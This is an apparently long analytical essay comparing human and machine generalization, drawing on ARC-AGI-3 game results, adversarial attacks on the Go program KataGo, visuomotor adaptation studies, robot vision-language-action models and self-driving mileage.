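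Models could do much more on the public games when they had a good way to record what they learned. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write each game's rules as a Python program, *G*, and check that it reproduced everything seen so far:

$$G(s_i, a_i) = s_{i+1} \quad \text{for every move } i$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the game before move *i*, and $a_i$ is the action taken. The agent then simplified the program and used it to plan its next moves. This is the same idea as EfficientZero V2's world model, except that the agent writes the model as code instead of training a network. Without game-specific instructions, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%.

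As with the static puzzles, a program that fits everything seen so far can still be wrong about what comes next. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that there is generally no way to fully check a model of an unfamiliar environment.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a simpler harness, a coding agent with a searchable log of its past moves. On the public games, the agent scored within 2–4 points of the strongest earlier harnesses or beat them, at about a fifth of the cost. Together with OpenAI's result, this suggests that poor memory caused a large part of the early failures.

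### GPT-6 Astra under two set-ups

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all models the same basic interface and lets each one carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table's figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

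| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because GPT-5.6's score came from the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

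The Adapter result is more relevant for comparing Astra with people, however, because the Adapter gives Astra a working memory of the game, which people already have, and no information about the rules. With the Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many per level.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even once models could finish the games. It now says this is still true of brute-force methods, but the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Botos and colleagues had found much the same for reasoning models in simpler games.

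The comparison of action counts still favors the models somewhat. ARC Prize paid people for each game they finished within a limited session, not for using fewer actions. People can often try an action faster than they can work out what it would do. The score includes every action but no measure of thinking, so people's higher counts may partly reflect a sensible way to play under those conditions.

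Astra also cost more than people did. If its $18,817 cost covers one attempt at each of the 55 games, that is about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 if they finished. At the 42% success rate for public games, that is about $35 per finished game, or about a tenth of Astra's cost. More reasoning lowered Astra's total cost, probably because it needed fewer moves.

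Astra's notes suggest how it reduced what it saw to a few rules. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps remained. In separate runs with the *PRO-LONG* harness, it could also write and run code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find a route, then others to fight guards and predict patrols, and it checked its predictions against the screen. Opus 4.7 had failed in May to build on what it learned from level to level in this way. The human testers, however, had no code to help them.

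### The results in November 2026

By November, models from three companies had nearly perfect scores on ARC Prize's list of results.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
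| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves nearly as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as GPT-6.2 but makes little progress in the games. The contrast is sharper between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which score almost the same on the static puzzles but are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. A model that is good at finding a rule from given examples evidently isn't always good at finding one by acting.

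This is less clear evidence about generalization, because the list doesn't show which harness produced each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says results can come from either one. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% is close to Astra's best Adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% came from the Standard harness. If DeepSeek and Inkling had only their own notes, better memory might help them too. Even so, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, far above either of them.

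### Practice on similar games

The rapid rise since March could also reflect practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial games in the same style. That would be easy, since ARC Prize has published the software that runs the games, at more than 2,000 frames per second. The paper argues that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles.

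ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit of practice by keeping most of the games hidden and giving them different rules, so a model can't succeed just by remembering the public ones. But practice could still teach a model that the first level is a tutorial, that every object probably has a purpose, and that later levels reuse earlier rules. Human testers had no such preparation. ARC Prize hasn't reported evidence that Astra trained on such games, and outsiders can't rule it out. A new set of games from other designers, in a different format, would better test how far Astra's skill extends.

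In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which looked like the failure to transfer that Sutskever and Patel describe. The gain from better memory fits Knoche's view that much of the remaining gap has ordinary engineering causes. Any gain from practice on similar games would fit Patel's view, because developers would again have closed a gap by supplying data for one kind of task. We don't know what the newer models trained on, so we can't say how much memory and practice each contributed.

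Either way, people no longer have a clear lead in figuring out small, unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize regards Astra's results as real progress toward generalization but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It notes that the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can test a rule once and rely on it afterward, and an exact program can describe the whole game. Both are much harder when results vary by chance or an opponent changes its strategy.

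## Go programs that lose to simple unfamiliar strategies

Go, like the games in ARC-AGI-3, involves no chance, but it has an opponent who can try something new. Go programs have beaten top professionals since 2016, after practicing on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy that loses to beginners but beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in 97% of games.

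### How a program learns by playing itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

Given a position *s*, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability *p*(*a* | *s*) for each possible move *a* and an estimate *v*(*s*) of the chance of winning. Like EfficientZero V2, the program searches before each move, using *p* to choose which continuations to explore and *v* to judge the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

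In training, KataGo plays both sides. It then adjusts the network so that *p* moves toward the search's preferences, π, and *v* toward the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{self-play}}\left[-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log p(a \mid s) - z\log v(s) - (1-z)\log(1-v(s))\right]$$

The training positions come almost entirely from games between copies of the same program. If the copies rarely create a certain shape, the network gets little practice judging it. If both copies misjudge the shape in the same way, neither will exploit the other's mistake.

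A general lack of data doesn't explain these losses. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the version of KataGo in the main experiments had trained on 2.9 billion positions. Someone who played ten 250-move games every day for 40 years would see about 37 million.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo:

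1. The adversary starts with random weights and learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query the network but can't see the weights.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new one won by capturing a large group, and it also beat KataGo without the added rule:

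| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

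Yet the adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a beginner. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, notes that the adversary still predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, but the researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped it much.

### Why KataGo misjudges a ring of stones

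The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the ring and the game.

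David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack. KataGo is a convolutional network, so information crosses the board from neighbor to neighbor, one layer at a time. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by adding them up along its stones. A simple version of this rule is

$$m^{(t+1)}_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i),\, k \neq j} m^{(t)}_{k \to i}$$

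Here $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and *N*(*i*) is the set of stones it touches. After each layer, a count *m* passes from stone *i* to stone *j*. This count includes *i*'s own liberties and the counts from its other neighbors. In a line or a branching shape, every count starts at one end and stops at another, but a ring has no ends, so the count can keep going around. If a ring has six liberties and the count goes around three times, it reaches 18, and a group in danger looks safe.

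Wu is more than 70% confident that something like this is happening. Changing one stone to break the ring often corrects KataGo's judgment, even when the change hardly affects the real situation. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a faulty rule for rings barely hurts the network's performance in training. The rule is a shortcut, like recognizing cows by the grass behind them, but in Go an opponent can create the unusual case on purpose.

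Search helps only partly, because it relies on the same faulty estimates until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The adversary learned to set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

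### How an amateur won

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a co-author of the paper, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

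Pelrine won by building a small group in the program's territory, letting the program surround it, and loosely surrounding the program's stones in turn. He also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He said a human opponent would find the maneuver "easy to spot", according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might find the moves that save the program's stones.

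The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either. Such a weak player would normally win no games against programs of that strength. Other people have used the strategy to beat several more programs. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

### Three defenses

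In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo at just 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defenses. The table gives the best ring-attack results at each search depth, where the two studies report an exact figure. The last column compares the total computation used for the adversary with the total used for the program it attacked.

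| Defense | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | | 10% |
| Added positions (May 2023) | 47% | | 13% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | | 78% | 467% |

Each version of KataGo faced a different adversary, so the rising figures for added positions don't mean that the extra practice made it worse. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* had predicted that KataGo would stay vulnerable for a while if attackers made the ring's capture unavoidable many moves before it happened. The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an attack without rings. KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't make the recapture it needed, because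 the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. That attack rarely worked when KataGo searched deeper.

For the second defense, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it practiced with, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But after more training, the adversary could generally win again with a ring of a different size, in a different place or with a different group inside. A person would find these variations about equally easy to defend against.

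This defense did make some attacks harder. An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The third defense tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. With deep search, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. But a retrained adversary still beat it 78% of the time. In one position that black should win, the transformer estimated white's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

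The transformer has the weakness too, so passing information between neighboring points on the board can't be the whole cause, though a transformer could still learn a similar faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. The weakness appeared early in training and generally grew as the transformer got stronger. Stronger programs may be more vulnerable because they waste fewer moves defending groups that look safe. Wang and colleagues saw an early version of KataGo survive some attacks by making unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do.

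KataGo had many chances to learn about rings. It trained on roughly 1.26 billion more positions between December 2022 and May 2024, and if 0.08% of them came from the added games, that is about a million. In the earlier formula, *n* + *km*, KataGo's very large *n* did not make *m* small, which is the pattern Patel describes. But the newest version tested is from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

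### Whether people would do better under the same attack

Nobody trains an opponent against a human player in this way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy* imagines a program that plays a professional, then travels back in time to play the same person again, millions of times. It might find a mistake that the professional reliably makes but has never noticed. So the lack of a known trick against human players is weak evidence that none exists, and the same problem arises with adversarial images.

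But this objection applies mainly to how the researchers found the weakness. Once they knew about it, Pelrine could exploit it without a computer, and the same attack worked on programs the adversary had never played. Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't require attacking people. A program fails it if an ordinary player could take over at some point in a game and consistently do much better, without knowing in advance what would happen. KataGo fails because an amateur would save the ring almost every time.

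That standard is one-sided, though. Professionals would fail the reverse test, because KataGo could improve on their moves in many ordinary games. But KataGo's skill is much less even than a person's, at least on this kind of position, since it can beat any professional and still miss a danger that a beginner would see.

People have exploitable blind spots too. Commenters in the same discussion mention optical illusions, stage magic, confidence tricks and chess openings that experts prepare to trap a particular opponent. These show that people can be fooled repeatedly, but none involves a beginner using a simple strategy to beat an expert at the expert's own game. The closest equivalent would be a series of odd but legal moves that let a weak player beat Go professionals, and the commenters knew of none.

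Several of them also expect that a professional who lost this way wouldn't lose to the same strategy again, while KataGo will keep losing until someone retrains it. This is plausible, but neither Wang's team nor Tseng's tested how people adapt after such a loss, and most players would see the danger the first time. The comparison is also unfair because people learn between games, while KataGo's developers have switched its learning off.

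A fairer experiment would start with people and programs of similar strength in ordinary games. Researchers would search for weaknesses in both, with the same limit on practice games, and then try the strategies they found on players who hadn't seen them. Both sides could learn after every loss. The researchers would measure how many losses each side needed to learn a reliable defense, and whether that defense still worked when the attacker changed the details.

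Even in that experiment, the players would start with different knowledge. KataGo's network starts from random weights and learns only Go, while a person comes to the game already knowing what a closed loop is. Knoche could therefore attribute the failure to missing priors and expect a system with broad pretraining to avoid it. A person can also use advice. Tseng and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack, but KataGo can learn only from more games.

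## Human motor learning and robot control

Evolution should have helped people most with physical skills, and Sutskever accepts it as an explanation for human skill at movement. A human lead over robots would therefore be weak evidence that people have a better general way of learning. But laboratory studies can measure how widely people apply a movement they have learned, and they find that some of this learning hardly generalizes.

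### Reaching with a rotated cursor

In a visuomotor-rotation experiment, a participant reaches for targets without seeing their arm. A cursor on a screen shows where the hand is, but a computer rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30°, so a reach straight toward the target sends the cursor off to one side. In a force-field experiment, the participant holds a robotic handle that pushes the hand off course during the reach.

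People correct part of the error on each attempt. In a simple model, if $x_n$ is the correction on reach *n*, *r* is the rotation and *b* is the share of the remaining error that a person corrects each time, then

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + b\,(r - x_n)$$

With a rotation of 30° and *b* = 0.2, the error falls to about 3° after ten reaches. Real participants in *Differences in Context and Feedback Result in Different Trajectories and Adaptation Strategies* learned at roughly this pace, hitting the target accurately from about the tenth reach onward.

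When the experimenter turns the rotation off, people miss in the opposite direction for a while. This aftereffect shows that part of the correction has become automatic, because someone who had only been aiming to one side on purpose could stop at once.

To measure generalization, researchers have people practice moving in one direction and then test them in others. According to *Context-dependent generalization*, such studies have shown that people build an internal model of how their movements relate to the results, rather than just memorizing a separate correction for each movement.

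### Corrections that stay local

This internal model covers only a small range of directions at first. A bell curve is a convenient way to describe how the correction fades:

$$\text{share of the correction applied} = e^{-\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here Δ is the angle between the practiced direction and the tested one, and σ is the tuning width. If σ were 30°, people would apply 61% of the correction to a target 30° away, 14% at 60° and 1% at 90°.

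Learning also generalized narrowly in an experiment where people twisted their hands instead of reaching. *Orientation control strategies and adaptation to a visuomotor perturbation* found no aftereffect for a target at right angles to the practiced one, only a slight shift in aim. Varied practice doesn't necessarily broaden generalization. In *Generalization of Stochastic Visuomotor Rotations*, the rotation varied from reach to reach around an average. More variation made people adapt more slowly and less completely, but their learning didn't generalize more widely.

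Day, Roemmich and colleagues (2016), in *Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement*, asked people to say where they were aiming before each reach. Their learning was strongest around that direction, not around the direction in which the hand moved. The center of the generalization curve can therefore differ from the target, and a test centered on another direction could give a wrong estimate of how far the learning spreads.

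Correcting only near the practiced direction is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what has changed. If the cursor drifts left on forward reaches, it might do so on reaches in every direction or only on forward ones, and practicing forward reaches doesn't reveal which. This is the same underspecification as in the cow and camel photos, and people mostly seem to choose the narrower rule. But when the cursor moves farther than the hand, as it does when someone raises a mouse's sensitivity, they appear to apply the correction in all directions.

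Motor learning carries over unevenly between arms and situations. *Characterization of the Adaptation to Visuomotor Rotations in the Muscle Synergies Space* reports that a rotation learned with one limb can transfer to another. *Substantial Generalization of Sensorimotor Learning from Bilateral to Unilateral Movement Conditions* reports that people who adapted to a force field while reaching with both arms kept much of that learning when reaching with one. But in the study where people adapted in about ten reaches, those who had already learned a force field corrected a rotation no faster than beginners.

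### Learning what kind of change to expect

People generalize much more broadly when they learn from practice what tends to vary. In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning* (Braun, Aertsen and colleagues, 2009), one group made 800 reaches while the rotation changed at random every eight reaches, between −90° and +90°. These roughly 100 rotations averaged about zero, so a person who learned only the average would have learned no correction. A control group reached without any rotation. Both groups then faced a constant rotation of +60°.

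The group with varied practice adapted faster. It also had less trouble when the rotation switched to −60°, although learning one rotation normally makes it harder to learn the opposite one.

A third group practiced ±60° rotations just as often, but the rest of its practice mixed rotation with stretching and slanting of the cursor's movements. This group did worse on the +60° test than the group that had practiced only rotations, and its initial aim improved more slowly than the control group's. Remembering similar angles therefore can't explain the benefit.

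Braun and his co-authors call this structural learning and compare it to riding many kinds of bicycle. A rider who has learned how bicycles differ needs to adjust only a few things on a new one. In the earlier formula, *n* + *km*, the 800 reaches count toward *n* and reduce *m* for every later rotation. Lake and Baroni's network benefited similarly from practicing on 100,000 invented languages.

Like the network, people did best within the family of tasks they had practiced. In a three-dimensional version of the experiment, a group that had practiced horizontal rotations still made some horizontal corrections when faced with a vertical rotation. In *Structure learning in action*, Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010) suggest that structural learning may explain the "unsurpassed flexibility" of human movement. That is plausible, but these experiments compare people only with other people.

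Part of this flexibility comes from deliberate thought. *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible* found that people express structural learning by consciously re-aiming in a way that fits the kind of change they practiced. Someone who realizes that the whole screen has turned can work out from one miss where to aim for every other target. Similarly, the best participants in the chess study organized separate facts into a ranking.

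The same paper distinguishes structural learning from savings, which is learning a task faster the second time, even after apparently forgetting it. Because savings involves the same task, it is evidence of memory more than of generalization.

Tool use also depends on learning how hand movements affect something else, and moving a cursor is a simple case. What transfers can depend on what people see as well as how their hands move. Wang and Müsseler (2012), in *Generalization of visuomotor adaptation depends on the spatial characteristic of visual workspace*, found that earlier practice with the same rotation helped more than practice with the opposite one when the screen had a parallel layout, but less when the layout was symmetrical.

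The automatic part of a new motor skill tends to stay close to what people practiced, while their understanding of the situation applies more widely. A robot needs both the automatic skill and the understanding, because it has to recognize what a new kitchen requires and close its gripper in the right place.

### From camera images to movements

Many robot developers now use vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence built to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. It runs on a wheeled robot with two arms, and it works in a loop:

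1. The model receives images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink".
2. It writes down the next small step, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them ten times into 50 movement commands, enough for one second.
4. The robot carries out commands from this sequence, and the model looks again.

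If *o* is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ is the small step and *a* is the sequence of commands, the model calculates

$$p(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = p(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})$$

The first factor determines what to do, and the second determines how to move. This division lets them learn from different data. Captioned web images can teach the model what a colander looks like, but not how hard to pull a drawer.

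Training is mostly imitation. People demonstrate a task by teleoperating a robot (controlling it remotely), and training makes the model more likely to move the robot the same way in the same situations. The model also starts from a network already trained on images and text, so it can recognize many household objects before it is trained on any robot data.

### Homes the robot has never seen

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in about 100 homes. These demonstrations made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

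Black and colleagues then tested the model in three real homes that were not in its training data. They report that the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The scores are based on completed steps, so a robot that moves half the dishes gets about half the points.

The researchers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested the models in mock homes. Each model saw the same number of unique samples, so only the variety of locations changed. Performance generally improved with more locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

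This is strong evidence of generalization to new rooms, but performance fell sharply without the training data from other robots and the web, even for a model trained in the test homes. The 400 hours were enough only because the model had learned a great deal elsewhere, which is also Knoche's point about learner drivers.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor to π0.5 on longer lists of instructions, three to six in a row, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. The new model did much better than π0.5. The paper also tested whether it would follow an instruction that went against the pattern in its training data, where robots always put trash in the bin and dishes in a tub. A model could succeed on that data by taking a shortcut, looking at the scene and ignoring the instruction, and earlier models failed when the researchers asked for the opposite. π0.7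 could usually put the dishes in the trash when told to.

### New objects, tasks and bodies

A robot that succeeds in new rooms may still fail with new objects. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) tests several methods on picking up objects, pouring and sweeping. One comparison method succeeded 46% of the time with familiar objects but never with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

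Better training narrows this gap. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLAct with a similar model trained without the extra robot pretraining. The table shows these results alongside those for π0.7.

| Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison method (2025) | 46% | 0% |
| Model without extra pretraining (2026) | 73.3% | 47.5% |
| VLAct (2026) | 86.6% | 82.5% |
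| π0.7 (2026) | often above 90% | 60–80% |

The rows come from different tests, and the two models in the middle had only ten trials per task, so small differences mean little. But the pretraining raised scores by 13 points on familiar table-cleaning and 35 points on long tasks with unfamiliar objects. It seems to have improved generalization in particular, not just overall skill.

New tasks are harder still. π0.7 could do some short ones without demonstrations, such as scooping rice into a cooker or spinning a desk fan. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the model completed only part of the task after a few false starts when the developers asked it to put a sweet potato in an air fryer.

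The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements. This partly answers Patel's complaint that people can teach students by talking to them but have to build custom training tasks for models.

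It is hard to tell how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus related data from another robot. Ai and colleagues admit that the training dataset is so large that they can't always say which tasks it includes.

π0.7 also transferred skills between robots. Most of its laundry-folding data came from a small two-armed robot and none came from the UR5e, a much heavier industrial arm, but it could still fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. It approached the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas people demonstrating on the small robot had often tilted the gripper. To guide its movements, π0.7 used pictures from a world model showing how the scene should look a few seconds later. The video-game agents practiced inside their world models, but π0.7 used its own only for guidance.

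### How success grows with variety

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured generalization using over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. Each model learned one task, such as pouring water. Its performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law with the number of training places and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping.

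The researchers used this finding to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon recording demonstrations in many places, with a different object in each. The resulting models succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects. The researchers estimated that 32 places with 50 demonstrations each, or 1,600 in total, would be enough for this level of performance. So fairly little data can teach a robot a single simple skill that works almost anywhere, if the data are varied.

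Variety helps larger models too. When Ai and colleagues removed the most diverse 20% of the robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new short tasks than when they removed a random 20%.

High reliability is likely to be expensive, however. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) combined 131 studies of how robot performance changes with the amount of data and found an average exponent of −0.276:

$$\text{error} \propto (\text{amount of data})^{-0.276}$$

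On this curve, halving the error takes about 12 times as much data, and cutting failures from 30% to 3% takes about 4,200 times as much. These figures are only a rough guide, because the average covers very different robots and tasks. Choosing more varied data could also reduce the amount needed.

Precision may also need its own data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth of generalization and physical precision are largely separate. A robot might recognize an unfamiliar plug in an unfamiliar room and still fail to line it up with the socket. In the rotation experiments, people's fine corrections also generalized less than their understanding of the task.

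### Learning to operate a robot

Patel claims that a person can learn to teleoperate any humanoid robot or robot arm "within hours". He says AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. He blames their inefficient learning for the small size of the robotics industry. He cites no study for either number.

The closest evidence comes from Ai and colleagues, who asked ten experienced operators to fold shirts with the UR5e arms. None had used the arms to fold shirts before, and none got a warm-up. Each operator made three attempts, with the same time limit and scoring as the model.

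| | Success rate | Share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

The operators made only 30 attempts, so their true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the two may not be equally good. Still, neither was clearly better at transferring the skill to a new body.

The operators in the study had an average of 375 hours of experience and came from the top 2% of the company's operators, so the study doesn't test whether a beginner can learn within hours. They may also have used the UR5e for other tasks. Their success on the first attempt makes Patel's claim plausible for people who already know how to teleoperate. Structural learning would help explain it, since someone who has controlled several robots knows what usually changes from one to the next.

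Teleoperation also helps to separate poor learning from poor hardware. A person folding a shirt by hand almost never fails. The same person working through a robot fails more often because of the machine, its controls or a lack of practice with them. If a model running the same robot does worse than the person, that further drop points to the model's learning. On the UR5e, people scored about 20 points lower through the robot than by hand, and the model lost almost nothing beyond that. Physical Intelligence says that these arms are hard to control because they are heavy and their grippers are imprecise.

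This result covers one task on one robot, and the developer ran the test itself. Failures elsewhere had mixed causes. Black and colleagues report that some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open, which is a hardware problem. The robot also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, which looks like poor generalization. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. That also looks like poor generalization, unless the model failed to keep track of its earlier actions.

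Sometimes the robot's arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. A person could feel the wet patch, but π0.5 and π0.7 receive only images and joint positions. A better learner might move the arm aside to look, but it couldn't detect a slipping cloth or a loose grip that the robot never sensed. But if operators can do a task without touch, the lack of touch doesn't explain the model's failure.

Patel's claim about people also weakens his explanation for the size of the industry. If anyone could run any robot well after a few hours, companies could already hire remote operators for dangerous work or jobs in places with high wages. One operator per robot would save less money than full automation, but the market should still be large. Since Patel describes robotics as far from its potential, the cost and limits of the machines are probably holding it back as well.

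Models also still seem to benefit from data from each new robot, as Patel would expect. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting customers upload data and fine-tune its models for their own machines. A fairer test of his claim would give beginners and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar robot, tasks and practice time, then compare how well they did on tasks they hadn't practiced.

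## Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, while fleets of self-driving cars have covered hundreds of millions or even billions of miles. This contrast, which people often quote as evidence that AI learns inefficiently, mixes up three standards: learning to drive at all, driving more safely than people, and handling rare events without specific training. A teenager with 30 hours of practice can drive, but not more safely than people in general, and a fleet's mileage is a poor guide to how well its cars handle rare events they weren't specifically trained for.

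### Miles and waking hours

Knoche puts the totals at about 200 million miles for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, and 10 billion for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which customers have to supervise. Both totals have since grown. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it adds about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026) puts Tesla's total at 10.1 billion in May, including 3.8 billion on city streets. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post by a seller of car accessories, puts it at 14 billion in late August. That is plausible, since Tesla's cars were already adding 28.8 million miles a day in May.

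Patel says that even if we count a teenager's 16 years of physical experience as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more. He doesn't show the calculation, but we can roughly reproduce it by assuming that everyone drives at 30 miles per hour and that a 16-year-old has been awake for 85,000 hours.

| | Miles | Hours | Multiple of 85,000 waking hours |
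|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's practice | 900 | 30 | |
| Waymo, no human driver | 271 million | 9 million | 106 |
| Tesla, supervised | 14 billion | 467 million | 5,500 |

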